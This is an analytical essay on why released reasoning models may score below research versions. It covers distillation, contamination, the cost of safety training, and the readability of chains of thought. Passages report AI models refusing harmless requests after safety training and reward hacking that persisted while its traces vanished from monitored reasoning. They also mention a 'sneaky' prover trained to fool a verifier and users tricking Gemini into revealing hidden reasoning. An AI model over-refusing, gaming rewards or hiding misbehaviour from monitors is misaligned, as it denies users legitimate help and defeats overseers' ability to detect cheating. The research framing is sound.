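A distilled model could match its teacher on well-known problems and do much worse on new ones. The 2025 AIME offers a rough test, because it took place after DeepSeek had released R1 and its students in January 2025. The Qwen team published scores for both years:

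| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 9.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 56.3 | 13.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 49.6 | 23.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 44.5 | 25.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 27.8 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (distilled) | 76.0 | 67.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (distilled) | 73.8 | 65.6 | 8.2 |

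The 32B student was 7 points behind its teacher, R1, on the 2024 contest and 20 points behind on the 2025 one, so a buyer who judged it by its 2024 score would have overestimated how close it was to R1. R1's score also dropped, which suggests that the 2025 problems were somewhat harder or that R1 had benefited from exposure to the older ones, but most of its students fell more than twice as far.

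Distillation doesn't always have such a large effect. The scores of the distilled Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B fell by about as much as Qwen3-32B's, and the score of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, also distilled, fell by 11.5 points. On-policy training may have prepared these models better for new problems. But Qwen3 came out two months after the 2025 contest, so its training data could have included the problems. The base models of DeepSeek's students might also have been trained on the 2024 problems, which would have inflated the students' 2024 scores. Thirty questions a year are too few to tell which explanation is right.

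### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. Because the two are the same size, this tests the effects of imitation more cleanly than distillation into a smaller model does. Researchers hoped it would provide the detailed feedback of on-policy distillation without a larger model.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, showed how self-distillation can weaken reasoning. They had DeepSeek's 7B distilled model solve 100 problems with and without a correct solution in the prompt. Without one, its answers averaged about 13,000 tokens and 183 uses of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the full solution, they averaged 1,900 tokens and 9 uses of such words.

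They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, either all written without help or all written with the solution in view. The first set barely changed its 2024 AIME score, from 54.8% to 51.0%. The second lowered that score to 20.2% and its MATH-500 score from 92% to 66%, because the model had learned to write as if it already had the answer. Some of the loss may be due to less test-time compute, since the answers in the second set were only about a sixth as long as those in the first. A developer that wants short, confident replies could cause the same damage by training on examples that look excellent.

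*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, a paper by MIT and IBM researchers, tested two popular methods on Qwen3 models and Olmo 3. The developers of one method, SDPO, had reported better programming scores than with reinforcement learning. Adhinarta and colleagues noticed that the developers had trained and tested on the same LiveCodeBench problems, holding back only some of the test cases used to check each program. Adhinarta's team instead split the problems in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, with four runs per method. The table shows the change in score, in points, on the unseen half after 200 steps.

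| Model | SDPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Qwen3-8B gained 23 points with SDPO on the problems it had trained on, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen a large improvement. SDPO training in one of four sciences also raised the model's score in that science about as much as reinforcement learning did, or more. But it lowered the average score in the other areas tested by 7 to 17 points, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly. Training on tool use was an exception and slightly raised the average elsewhere.

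The second method, OPSD, did raise mathematics scores, but the gain depended on the teacher's thinking mode rather than the reference solution, contrary to its developers' explanation. The teacher copy of Qwen3 reasoned in thinking mode with a reference solution in its prompt, and the student answered in non-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B's average on three contests rose from 19.3% to 33.1%. Adhinarta and colleagues changed one part of this setup at a time. The student scored 33.2% when the teacher's prompt contained the solution to an unrelated problem, and 44.6% when it contained no solution. When they restored the correct solution but switched off the teacher's thinking, the student scored 19.5%, and the gain disappeared.

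The student had learned to think even in the mode meant to skip thinking. Across the Qwen3 models, answers became about three to six times as long, and some students often wrote the end-of-reasoning marker when no reasoning block was open. The higher score came largely from more test-time compute. With normal thinking turned on, the finished student scored only about 2 points higher than before, with or without the solution. These results cover two recipes and two model families, and newer versions of self-distillation may do better.

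### Which products are distilled

DeepSeek has confirmed that its six small R1 models are distilled, and the Qwen team has confirmed the same for the six smaller models in the original Qwen3 release. Li and colleagues list MiMo and GLM-5 among models post-trained with on-policy distillation. Developers also use that technique to combine several specialist models into one, so its use doesn't show that either model is a cheaper copy of a larger one.

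It is unknown whether the released o3 or Deep Think was distilled from the version that earned the announced scores. OpenAI said that the production o3 was a different model from the preview, which could mean that it was distilled or that it was trained separately. Low prices and fast replies don't prove distillation, since a developer can achieve both by making the original model reason for less time.

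## Safety and preference training: how much reasoning it costs

A product that keeps the research version's full size still goes through safety and preference training. Researchers were measuring how much this training reduces performance before reasoning models existed, and some at Anthropic were writing about an "alignment tax" in 2021. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human preferences and found that its scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced the loss by mixing in pretraining gradients, so that each update both favored the replies people preferred and raised the probability of ordinary text from the pretraining data. The model therefore kept training on what it had learned earlier.

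OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report found that the model's confidence matched its accuracy before post-training. When it gave answers a 70% probability, for example, about 70% of them were right. After post-training the match was much worse, although the model's scores on multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed.

Learning to reason can undo a model's earlier safety training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matching chat models. In a test of distilled models, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. Developers therefore tend to repeat safety training after the model has learned to reason, when it has more reasoning ability to lose.

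### The Safety Tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability models lose in this second round. They took three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Alibaba chat model: s1.1, LIMO and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model. They fine-tuned each one on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the data five times and updating every weight.

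They tried two kinds of refusal. In DirectRefusal, a dataset they built, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. The other 1,000 examples came from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which the model considers each request at length before declining. To measure safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and counted the answers that an automatic judge rated harmful. The table shows the results for s1.1, in percent.

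| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model (s1.1) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 after bare refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 after refusals with reasoning | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on bare refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score in half. The model then scored below the chat model it was built from, so it lost more than its reasoning training had added. Training on refusals with reasoning lowered the score by 7 points and prevented only about half of the harmful answers. The AIME drop in that row is three questions, which could be chance, but the other two scores fell as well.

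Safety training reduced reasoning more in some models than in others. On GPQA, DeepSeek's model lost 15 points after training on bare refusals but only 1 after training on SafeChain, which also did little for its safety, lowering harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was so small because another R1 model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the style was familiar. LIMO lost 8 points after training on SafeChain and became no safer.

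SafeChain had reported that its data could even improve reasoning on some benchmarks. The findings may differ because SafeChain's data also contains harmless requests, while Huang's team used only harmful ones.

The experiment was harsher than a typical commercial pipeline because the model was trained for five passes only on requests it should refuse, with no mathematics or ordinary questions. The team used only supervised fine-tuning and cautions that reinforcement learning might give different results. The safety measure was also strict enough to count a correct answer to "what is the f word in spanish?" as harmful.

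### Why short refusals could end reasoning early

Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model when to write the marker that ends its chain of thought. In DirectRefusal, that marker always follows the same six words. Over five passes, the model trains on this pattern 5,000 times and never on a hard problem that needs a long chain of thought. It could learn to write short chains of thought just for harmful requests or for all requests, since both behaviors fit the data equally well.

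Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found signs that refusing spreads beyond harmful requests. They trained a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal and gave it harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The model answered all of them before the training and about half afterwards. Its responses to MATH-500 problems also shared little wording with the original model's, which the team attributes to stock refusal phrases. Refusing a math problem lowers a model's score even if the model could still solve it.

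Training a model to think briefly can greatly lower its score, even without any safety data. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek's 7B distilled model on brief solutions. Its responses to AIME 2024 problems shrank from about 10,600 tokens to 600, and its score fell from 51.7% to 11.3%. The team had frozen all the original weights and trained the new behavior into one added layer, so the model kept its ability and returned to its old score when that layer was switched off.

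Some of the loss in *Safety Tax* may be of this kind, but probably not all of it. The original chat model, which had no training in long reasoning, still scored 8 points higher than s1.1 did after training on bare refusals.

### Turning up the strength of alignment

Zhu and colleagues used the same added layer to measure how scores change as preference training gets stronger. They fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on conversations, then trained the layer on pairs of responses ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. As the model writes, the software scores every possible next token with and without the layer and combines the two:

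combined score = λ × score with the layer + (1 − λ) × score without it

At λ = 0 the preference training has no effect, at λ = 1 it has its normal effect, and higher values exaggerate it. For example, a token that scores 2 without the layer and 3 with it gets a combined score of 4 at λ = 2. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

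| λ | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 54.7 | 61.1 |

Qwen's math score fell at every step, by 17 points in total. Llama's rose at first but ended 2.3 points below where it started, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 1,319 questions. At λ = 1, the strength the team trained, the same preference data had lowered Qwen's score by 9.5 points and may have helped Llama, which gained 3.6.

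Neither of these is a large reasoning model, and neither writes long chains of thought. GSM8K is also far easier than the AIME, and the training rewarded preferred replies of all kinds, not refusals in particular. The results make a gradual trade-off plausible for some chat models, but we can't use them to estimate how many points o3 or R1 would lose.

Xie and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment on a reasoning model, varying the number of bare refusals used in training. As the number rose from 100 to 600, the reasoning accuracy of s1.1-7B fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Another experiment in the same paper gives 29.0% for what appears to be the same 600-example condition, so the figures are rough, but the decline is much larger than that discrepancy. Most of those examples may have been unnecessary, since ten raised the model's average safety score from 38% to 89%, and 1,000 raised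 it to 99.5%.

### Keeping the model close to its earlier self

Several remedies limit how far safety training can move the model. The most common is a KL penalty toward the model as it was before the training:

objective = reward − β × KL divergence from the earlier model

A larger β penalizes changes to the model's output probabilities more heavily. Doubling λ in Zhu's experiment has approximately the same effect as halving β, so Qwen's column in the table also shows roughly how a stronger KL penalty would preserve more of the mathematics and less of the preferred behavior. The InstructGPT team found that mixing in pretraining text worked better than raising the penalty.

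*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, safer through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Despite the penalty, the model's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, while the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%.

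Their own method did better. It makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy's responses, and moves the weights in the directions that scored well. Each step also pulls the weights back toward their starting values. Unsafe responses fell to 9.9%, and the model solved only one fewer mathematics problem than before. Without the pull toward the starting values, the method did worse on both measures, with 13.8% unsafe responses and a mathematics score of 91.5%.

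This is an example of a reasoning model becoming measurably safer with almost no loss in mathematics performance. It doesn't prove that the new method beats reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues ran each method once, with 1,000 training prompts for reinforcement learning and 30 for their own, and a gap of nine problems out of 200 could be partly luck.

Developers can also average the weights from before and after safety training. With equal shares, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Yong Lin and colleagues compared several remedies for the alignment tax and got the best results from this kind of averaging, though a slight loss remained. Their tests covered skills such as translation and reading comprehension, so they don't show whether averaging would preserve long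 chains of thought.

Low-rank updates limit how training can change a model's weights. Full fine-tuning can separately alter each of the 16.8 million entries in a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix. A rank-1 update adds the product of one column and one row, which takes only 8,192 numbers to specify. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), rank-1 updates were enough to teach refusals to three distilled R1 models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training data was DirectRefusal, which had sharply lowered reasoning scores in *Safety Tax*. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and their reasoning scores stayed close to the originals, with slight drops on some tests and gains on others.

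Xue and Mirzasoleiman think this works because refusing is a simple behavior that depends on one or a few directions in the weights. Full fine-tuning changed roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers, many of which could matter for reasoning. The method failed to preserve instruction following in an ordinary chat model. That fits their theory that simpler skills are easier to disrupt, but it also means the method may not protect everything a product needs.

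### Replaying reasoning problems during safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat much of the alignment tax as forgetting, which is also a likely reason for Qwen3's losses after general chat training. They say the choice of data and overly broad refusals can also lower scores. The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which means training on the old material again. InstructGPT's training did this with pretraining gradients. For a reasoning model, the material to replay is mathematics and programming.

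*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) combines replay with a correction to the updates. At each step, it calculates the directions that would most improve safety and reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. Suppose the best direction for reasoning is to raise one weight, and the safety update would lower that weight by 0.5 and raise another by 1. The correction cancels the decrease and keeps the increase. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the directions shift as the weights change.

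The full method raised the average safety score of DeepSeek's 7B distilled model from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the model's average on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Reinforcement learning with a single safety reward left that average at 61.8% and produced a less safe model. Removing the replayed problems from the full method lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.5 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 3.6, so replay seems to matter, though these differences are small for single training runs.

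The paper describes the tax as effectively eliminated. That is fair for the averages, which rose slightly for the 1.5B and 14B models. But the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. This drop is hard to see in the model's average because the average covers five tests, and scores on three of the others rose slightly.

The safety training also made the 7B model refuse more harmless requests, which reasoning benchmarks don't measure. Its refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from about 5% to 48%. Adding examples of such requests with helpful answers brought the rate down to 22%.

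### Refusals in the model's own words

Putting reasoning into the safety data seemed to help in *Safety Tax*, but later results are mixed. Xie's team also trained s1.1-7B on R1-ACT, a dataset whose examples include reasoning about whether each request is harmful. The model's reasoning average fell from 57.8% to 21.1%, almost as low as the 18.5% it reached with bare refusals. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that bare refusals did less damage than long ones. With low-rank updates on Qwen3-1.7B, bare refusals lowered the reasoning score by 0.9 points and SafeChain's long refusals lowered it by 3.9.

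Both teams suspect that who wrote the examples matters more. Text from another model or a person has unfamiliar wording and habits, and learning to imitate it can disturb the model's normal reasoning. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B reword the DirectRefusal examples, including the one-line thoughts, before training on them. The model then averaged 48.7% on reasoning, compared with 18.5% after training on the original examples, but this was still 9 points below its average before training. Its safety score was 96.3% with the reworded examples and 99.5% with the originals. For s1.1-32B, rewording reduced the loss in reasoning from 21 points to 8.

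These losses may be exaggerated. Xie's tests cut off each response after 5,000 tokens, and an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B chat model scored only 19.2% on MATH-500, far below its usual result. Some models evidently lost points for reasons other than their mathematical ability.

Combining the rewording with a low-rank update removed the reasoning loss. The reasoning average was 59.2%, slightly above the original, and the safety score was 98.7%. With the unmodified refusals, the same kind of update also preserved reasoning, but the safety score stayed at its starting value of 38.3%, so the model had learned almost nothing. A small loss in reasoning is therefore worth reporting only if the training also made the model safer.

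Lee's team trained the model on refusals it wrote itself. They told it that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and reply, and discarded any response that a separate safety model judged unsafe. They left the added instruction out of the training data so that the model would learn to refuse without it, and they included the model's own answers to harmless requests. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score fell by 1.0 point, compared with 4.3 points after training on bare refusals. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 0.5 points, and its harmful responses on one test dropped from 36.1% to 9.6%. It refused 2% of harmless requests, compared with 62% after training on bare refusals.

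### How much of the tax remains

Some studies find that safety training barely reduces reasoning scores, even when the training data is crude. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B averaged 74.5% on four reasoning tests before training on bare refusals and 74.3% afterward. Two other safety datasets raised its average slightly. *Safety Tax* reported a 31-point loss, but the experiments differed in at least two ways. Lee's team used low-rank updates, while Huang's changed every weight. Qwen3-4B was also fairly safe to begin with, giving harmful responses to 8% of the requests in one test, so the training had less to change. The 0.6B model started out much less safe and lost more accuracy.

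Fine-tuning every weight on refusals alone therefore still lowers a model's reasoning scores in 2026. With low-rank updates, replay or refusals in the model's own words, many of the measured losses are about a point or less, which is too small to distinguish from chance on these tests. But training on refusals in the model's own words without low-rank updates still left s1.1-7B 9 points and s1.1-32B 8 points below their original averages, and training on bare refusals lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by 4.3 points even with low-rank updates. A stable average can also hide a drop on one benchmark, as it did with LiveCodeBench.

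Commercial developers have used some of these remedies for years. DeepSeek, for example, kept training R1 on reasoning tasks in the last round of training and added preference rewards only near the end. OpenAI has not published how it trained o3, but if it took similar care, safety training alone probably would not explain a 23-point drop.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The largest test is in *SAVeR²*, which gave the full 671-billion-parameter R1 additional safety training on 15,000 prompts. Afterward, its chain of thought correctly identified the danger in 73% of harmful requests, up from 38%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The loss is small, but MMLU depends much less on long reasoning than the contest problems usually reported when research versions are announced.

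## Readable reasoning: experiments on what it costs

Users of a chat product expect to understand what it writes, but the R1 results did not settle how much reasoning ability a developer gives up to make its writing readable. "Readable" can mean that a person can follow and check the final answer, that the reasoning is in the user's own language, or that the chain of thought makes sense to a reader in any language. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote polished replies after chains of thought full of odd words and repeated phrases. Researchers have mostly studied the three separately, and the loss in reasoning ability differs among them.

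### Final answers that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured the trade-off between accuracy and readability on grade-school math problems. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The team then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that these judges made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of less trained models. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

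To keep the solutions checkable, the team set up a game between this large model, the prover, and a much weaker verifier pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the current and earlier provers. The prover then trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next training set, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

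The reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. Above the average, a helpful solution gains its margin if it is correct and loses that margin if it is not. Suppose the average score is 1.2:

- a correct solution that scores 2.0 gets +0.8
- a wrong solution that scores 2.0 gets −0.8
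- a correct solution that scores 1.0 gets −1

The reward therefore penalizes the helpful prover more for an unconvincing right answer than for a mildly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because training went worse with an alternative that put correctness first. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this choice rather than from legibility itself.

Training with the prover-verifier game raised accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax. People judged the helpful prover's final solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's.

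The 20-point loss depends on the size of the verifier. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover did well at mathematics but its solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was ten times smaller than the usual one, training became unstable, and the provers were weak and their solutions hard to read. The team tested only one set of fairly easy problems.

The experiment's design gives a bigger reason to doubt that a chat product would lose this much accuracy. The chain of thought was also the solution that people read, so any training for clarity acted directly on the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues warn that their estimate may therefore be too pessimistic. They suggest letting one model reason without having to be clear and training a second to turn the result into a clear explanation.

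Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to solve grade-school problems, then trained a translator to rewrite that model's solutions so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check them. The translator had to keep each solution's answer, even if it was wrong. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
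| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with a version of the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people, and observed only that they became shorter and more structured. The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage, because the single model had to write its checkable solution straight away, while the translator started from a finished one. Kim and Lee acknowledge that not having a finished solution to work from may be another main cause of the older method's low score.

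Many products already work roughly this way. R1, for example, reasons first and then writes a summary for the user, and DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the summary.

Some customers also need answers in a strict format that other software can read. Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models reasoned worse when they had to reply in formats such as JSON, which labels each piece of data. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, blamed the prompts in its reply, *Say What You Mean* (2024). When it tested a small Llama model on the same tasks, structured replies did slightly better than free text. The company had a commercial interest in that result, but putting the answer first is a flaw in the original test. A reasoning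 model avoids this flaw by finishing its chain of thought before the format applies.

### Reasoning in the user's language

DeepSeek found only a slight loss on coding when it rewarded a small distilled model for staying in one language. Other experiments found larger losses. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that preventing a Chinese-English model from switching languages lowered its MATH-500 score by 5.6 points. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi et al., 2025) reports that models prompted to reason in the user's language did so more often but gave fewer correct answers. Fine-tuning on 100 examples made them better at staying in the language, but some of the accuracy loss remained.

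In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training three small reasoning models, which they tested on mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. One method rewarded only correct answers, and another added a bonus of 0.1 for using the question's language. R3S is the team's own method. The table shows average accuracy over the five languages, in percent.

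| Model | Correct answers only | With language bonus | R3S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.9 | 32.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1 | 36.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 55.6 | 63.7 |

When rewarded only for correct answers, the two Qwen3 models never reasoned in the question's language. With the bonus, they did so 99.9% of the time, but their accuracy was 7 to 11 points lower.

The loss seems to come from reasoning in a less practiced language, not from adding a second reward. With the bonus, the DeepSeek model learned to reason in French, and its accuracy on French questions was 10 points lower than without the bonus. On Korean questions, it kept reasoning in another language despite the bonus, and its accuracy was less than 1 point lower.

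R3S is designed to provide that practice. If a model gets every attempt at a Thai problem wrong, reinforcement learning has no correct reasoning to reinforce. R3S has the model solve problems in English and translate the ones it can solve reliably. R3S keeps a translation only if the model can solve the translated problem, which catches errors such as turning "parallelogram" into "quadrilateral". The model then tries the problem in the new language. If all attempts fail, it gets a hint of about 200 tokens from one of its correct English solutions.

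R3S closed almost the whole gap for Qwen3-1.7B and all of it for Qwen3-4B, while the DeepSeek model still trailed by about 6 points. The comparison is imperfect because R3S also trains the model on translation and on the original English problems. A simpler combination of translation and reasoning practice, without R3S's two main innovations (the filter and the hints), reached 60.3% on Qwen3-4B, so more than half of R3S's advantage over the language bonus came from something else. Still, much of the drop in score from reasoning in the user's language appears to come from a lack of training, which a developer can supply.

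### How a chain of thought becomes strange

A reward for correct answers is the same for any text that leads to the right result, so it barely constrains the wording. Training also gives credit to every token in a successful attempt, including tokens that didn't help. In the earlier example of DeepSeek's algorithm, the 4 correct attempts each got a value of about +1.7 and the 12 wrong ones about −0.6. If an odd word happens to appear in three correct attempts and three wrong ones, its values add up to about +3.5, and training makes the word more likely.

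For a useless word, such accidents should roughly cancel out over many questions, but not exactly, and the reward doesn't bring a word back to its usual frequency once it has drifted. A KL penalty toward the starting model would do that, but DeepSeek kept replacing the model it used for comparison, so slow drift could continue.

Drift can also be useful when a developer penalizes long answers, because a word that stands for a whole idea saves tokens, as abbreviations do in notes. Someone who reads only the finished chain of thought has to guess what the word has come to mean.

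In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) looked for illegible text in the reasoning of 14 models. Most produced some, except Anthropic's Claude models, then returned to perfectly readable language for the final answer. Legibility got worse on harder questions. R1 scored only slightly better than R1-Zero, with average illegibility ratings of 4.30 and 4.59, even though DeepSeek had put considerable effort into making R1 readable.

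Other researchers dispute how common the problem is. One reported reading hundreds of chains of thought from DeepSeek and other developers without finding anything similar that seemed natural. Some blamed hosting companies, whose software can garble the output. A defender of the paper replied that Jose had since shown this did not fully explain the results.

### Whether the strange text helps

Jose then made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, and accuracy fell by 53%. The simplest interpretation is that the illegible parts contained useful reasoning, perhaps compressed into a form that people can't follow. If so, training the model to write plainly could lower its scores.

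In the same paper, however, when models answered the same question repeatedly, Jose found no correlation between how legible an attempt was and whether it was correct. This fits the view that the odd text is a harmless by-product of training that never discouraged it.

Both results could be true of the same passage. Deleting it removes any calculation it contains along with the strange wording, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the wording was necessary. Paraphrasing is a better test because it changes the wording and keeps the content. In some cases, paraphrasing the illegible passages restored accuracy, which suggests that, at least in those cases, the model needed the content but not the odd wording.

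Wording may still matter somewhat. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models were mostly robust to changes in their chains of thought, though style had some effect. The changes also significantly affected how efficiently the models reasoned. A plainer chain of thought might therefore need more tokens to reach the same answer, which would lower scores only if the model reached a token limit.

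### Did safety training make o3's reasoning stranger?

o3 is the most extreme well-known case. Its chains of thought used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does. Such words were more common on science questions than in tests of whether the model would scheme against its developers, so they were not just a reaction to being asked about safety.

In a 2026 forum debate, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning argued that critics were confusing two effects. According to the researcher, reinforcement learning on correct answers had gradually changed what some words meant, and this change already appeared in transcripts from before o3's safety training. The researcher said the long runs of repeated words came almost entirely from the safety training. OpenAI says o3 can reason about its safety policies through a method called deliberative alignment, which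 includes fine-tuning on chains of thought.

If this is right, preparing o3 for release made its reasoning less readable, whereas DeepSeek's changes were meant to make reasoning more readable. The repetition might also have lowered o3's scores by using up tokens, but this is a guess, because no published test compares its scores with and without the repetition.

Others in the debate agreed that the repetition was probably useless but doubted that reinforcement learning normally produces strange reasoning. They pointed out that models from Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi team and others reason in language much closer to ordinary English, and that some of these models are more capable than o3. They thought the style of a chain of thought depends on details of the training and on the examples a model starts from.

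The first researcher replied that those developers may have trained their models to reason readably. DeepSeek certainly did, and Anthropic accidentally gave its grading software access to the reasoning of several recent models during part of their training. The skeptics objected that this makes the theory untestable, because any model's readable reasoning can be attributed to training that outsiders can't see.

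That objection is good, and the debate did not settle what causes strange reasoning. But both sides' evidence suggests that keeping reasoning readable need not reduce performance much. Some of the other models surpassed o3 even though their reasoning was readable. Even the researcher who considered drift the default thought that inexpensive remedies probably existed and would not greatly reduce performance.

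### Products that hide the raw reasoning

Developers can hide a model's chain of thought and show chat users a summary, so the original doesn't have to be readable. OpenAI has done this since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in 2025. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model whose reasoning users could read, but Anthropic switched to summaries a month later with the Claude 4 models.

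In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that Gemini's detailed thinking had vanished from AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models. One claimed to have found many ways to trick the model into revealing the raw text.

Developers can't hide the reasoning of a model that people run on their own computers. DeepSeek's R1 shows its full chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes two open-weight models that do the same.

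A summary written after the reasoning is finished can't lower a benchmark score, so the need to show users something readable is a weak explanation for the gap between the announced and released versions of o3 and Deep Think. It is a better explanation for R1, whose users see its full reasoning, but R1 matched or beat R1-Zero on most reasoning tests.

Even when the chain of thought is hidden, training a model to write polite, tidy replies can change how it reasons, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the reply. Safety training may also include examples of reasoning, as it did for o3. Developers also want to read the hidden reasoning, because it can reveal that a model is cheating or planning something harmful.

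### Training the text and training the behavior

Developers usually can't change a model's reasoning style with an instruction. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a benchmark question with a rule for the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The frontier models followed the rule between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often the chain of thought included a statement that it was breaking the rule, and the violations continued anyway. Reinforcement learning reduced compliance, in one Olmo 3 model by more than a factor of ten over the course of training.

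Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that it has much stronger control over its chain of thought than other models, including newer ones. Nobody noticed when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

Training changes the text more reliably than instructions do, but it may not change the behavior that the text describes. Google found an example when it analyzed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng, gives the results:

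- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning
- features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions
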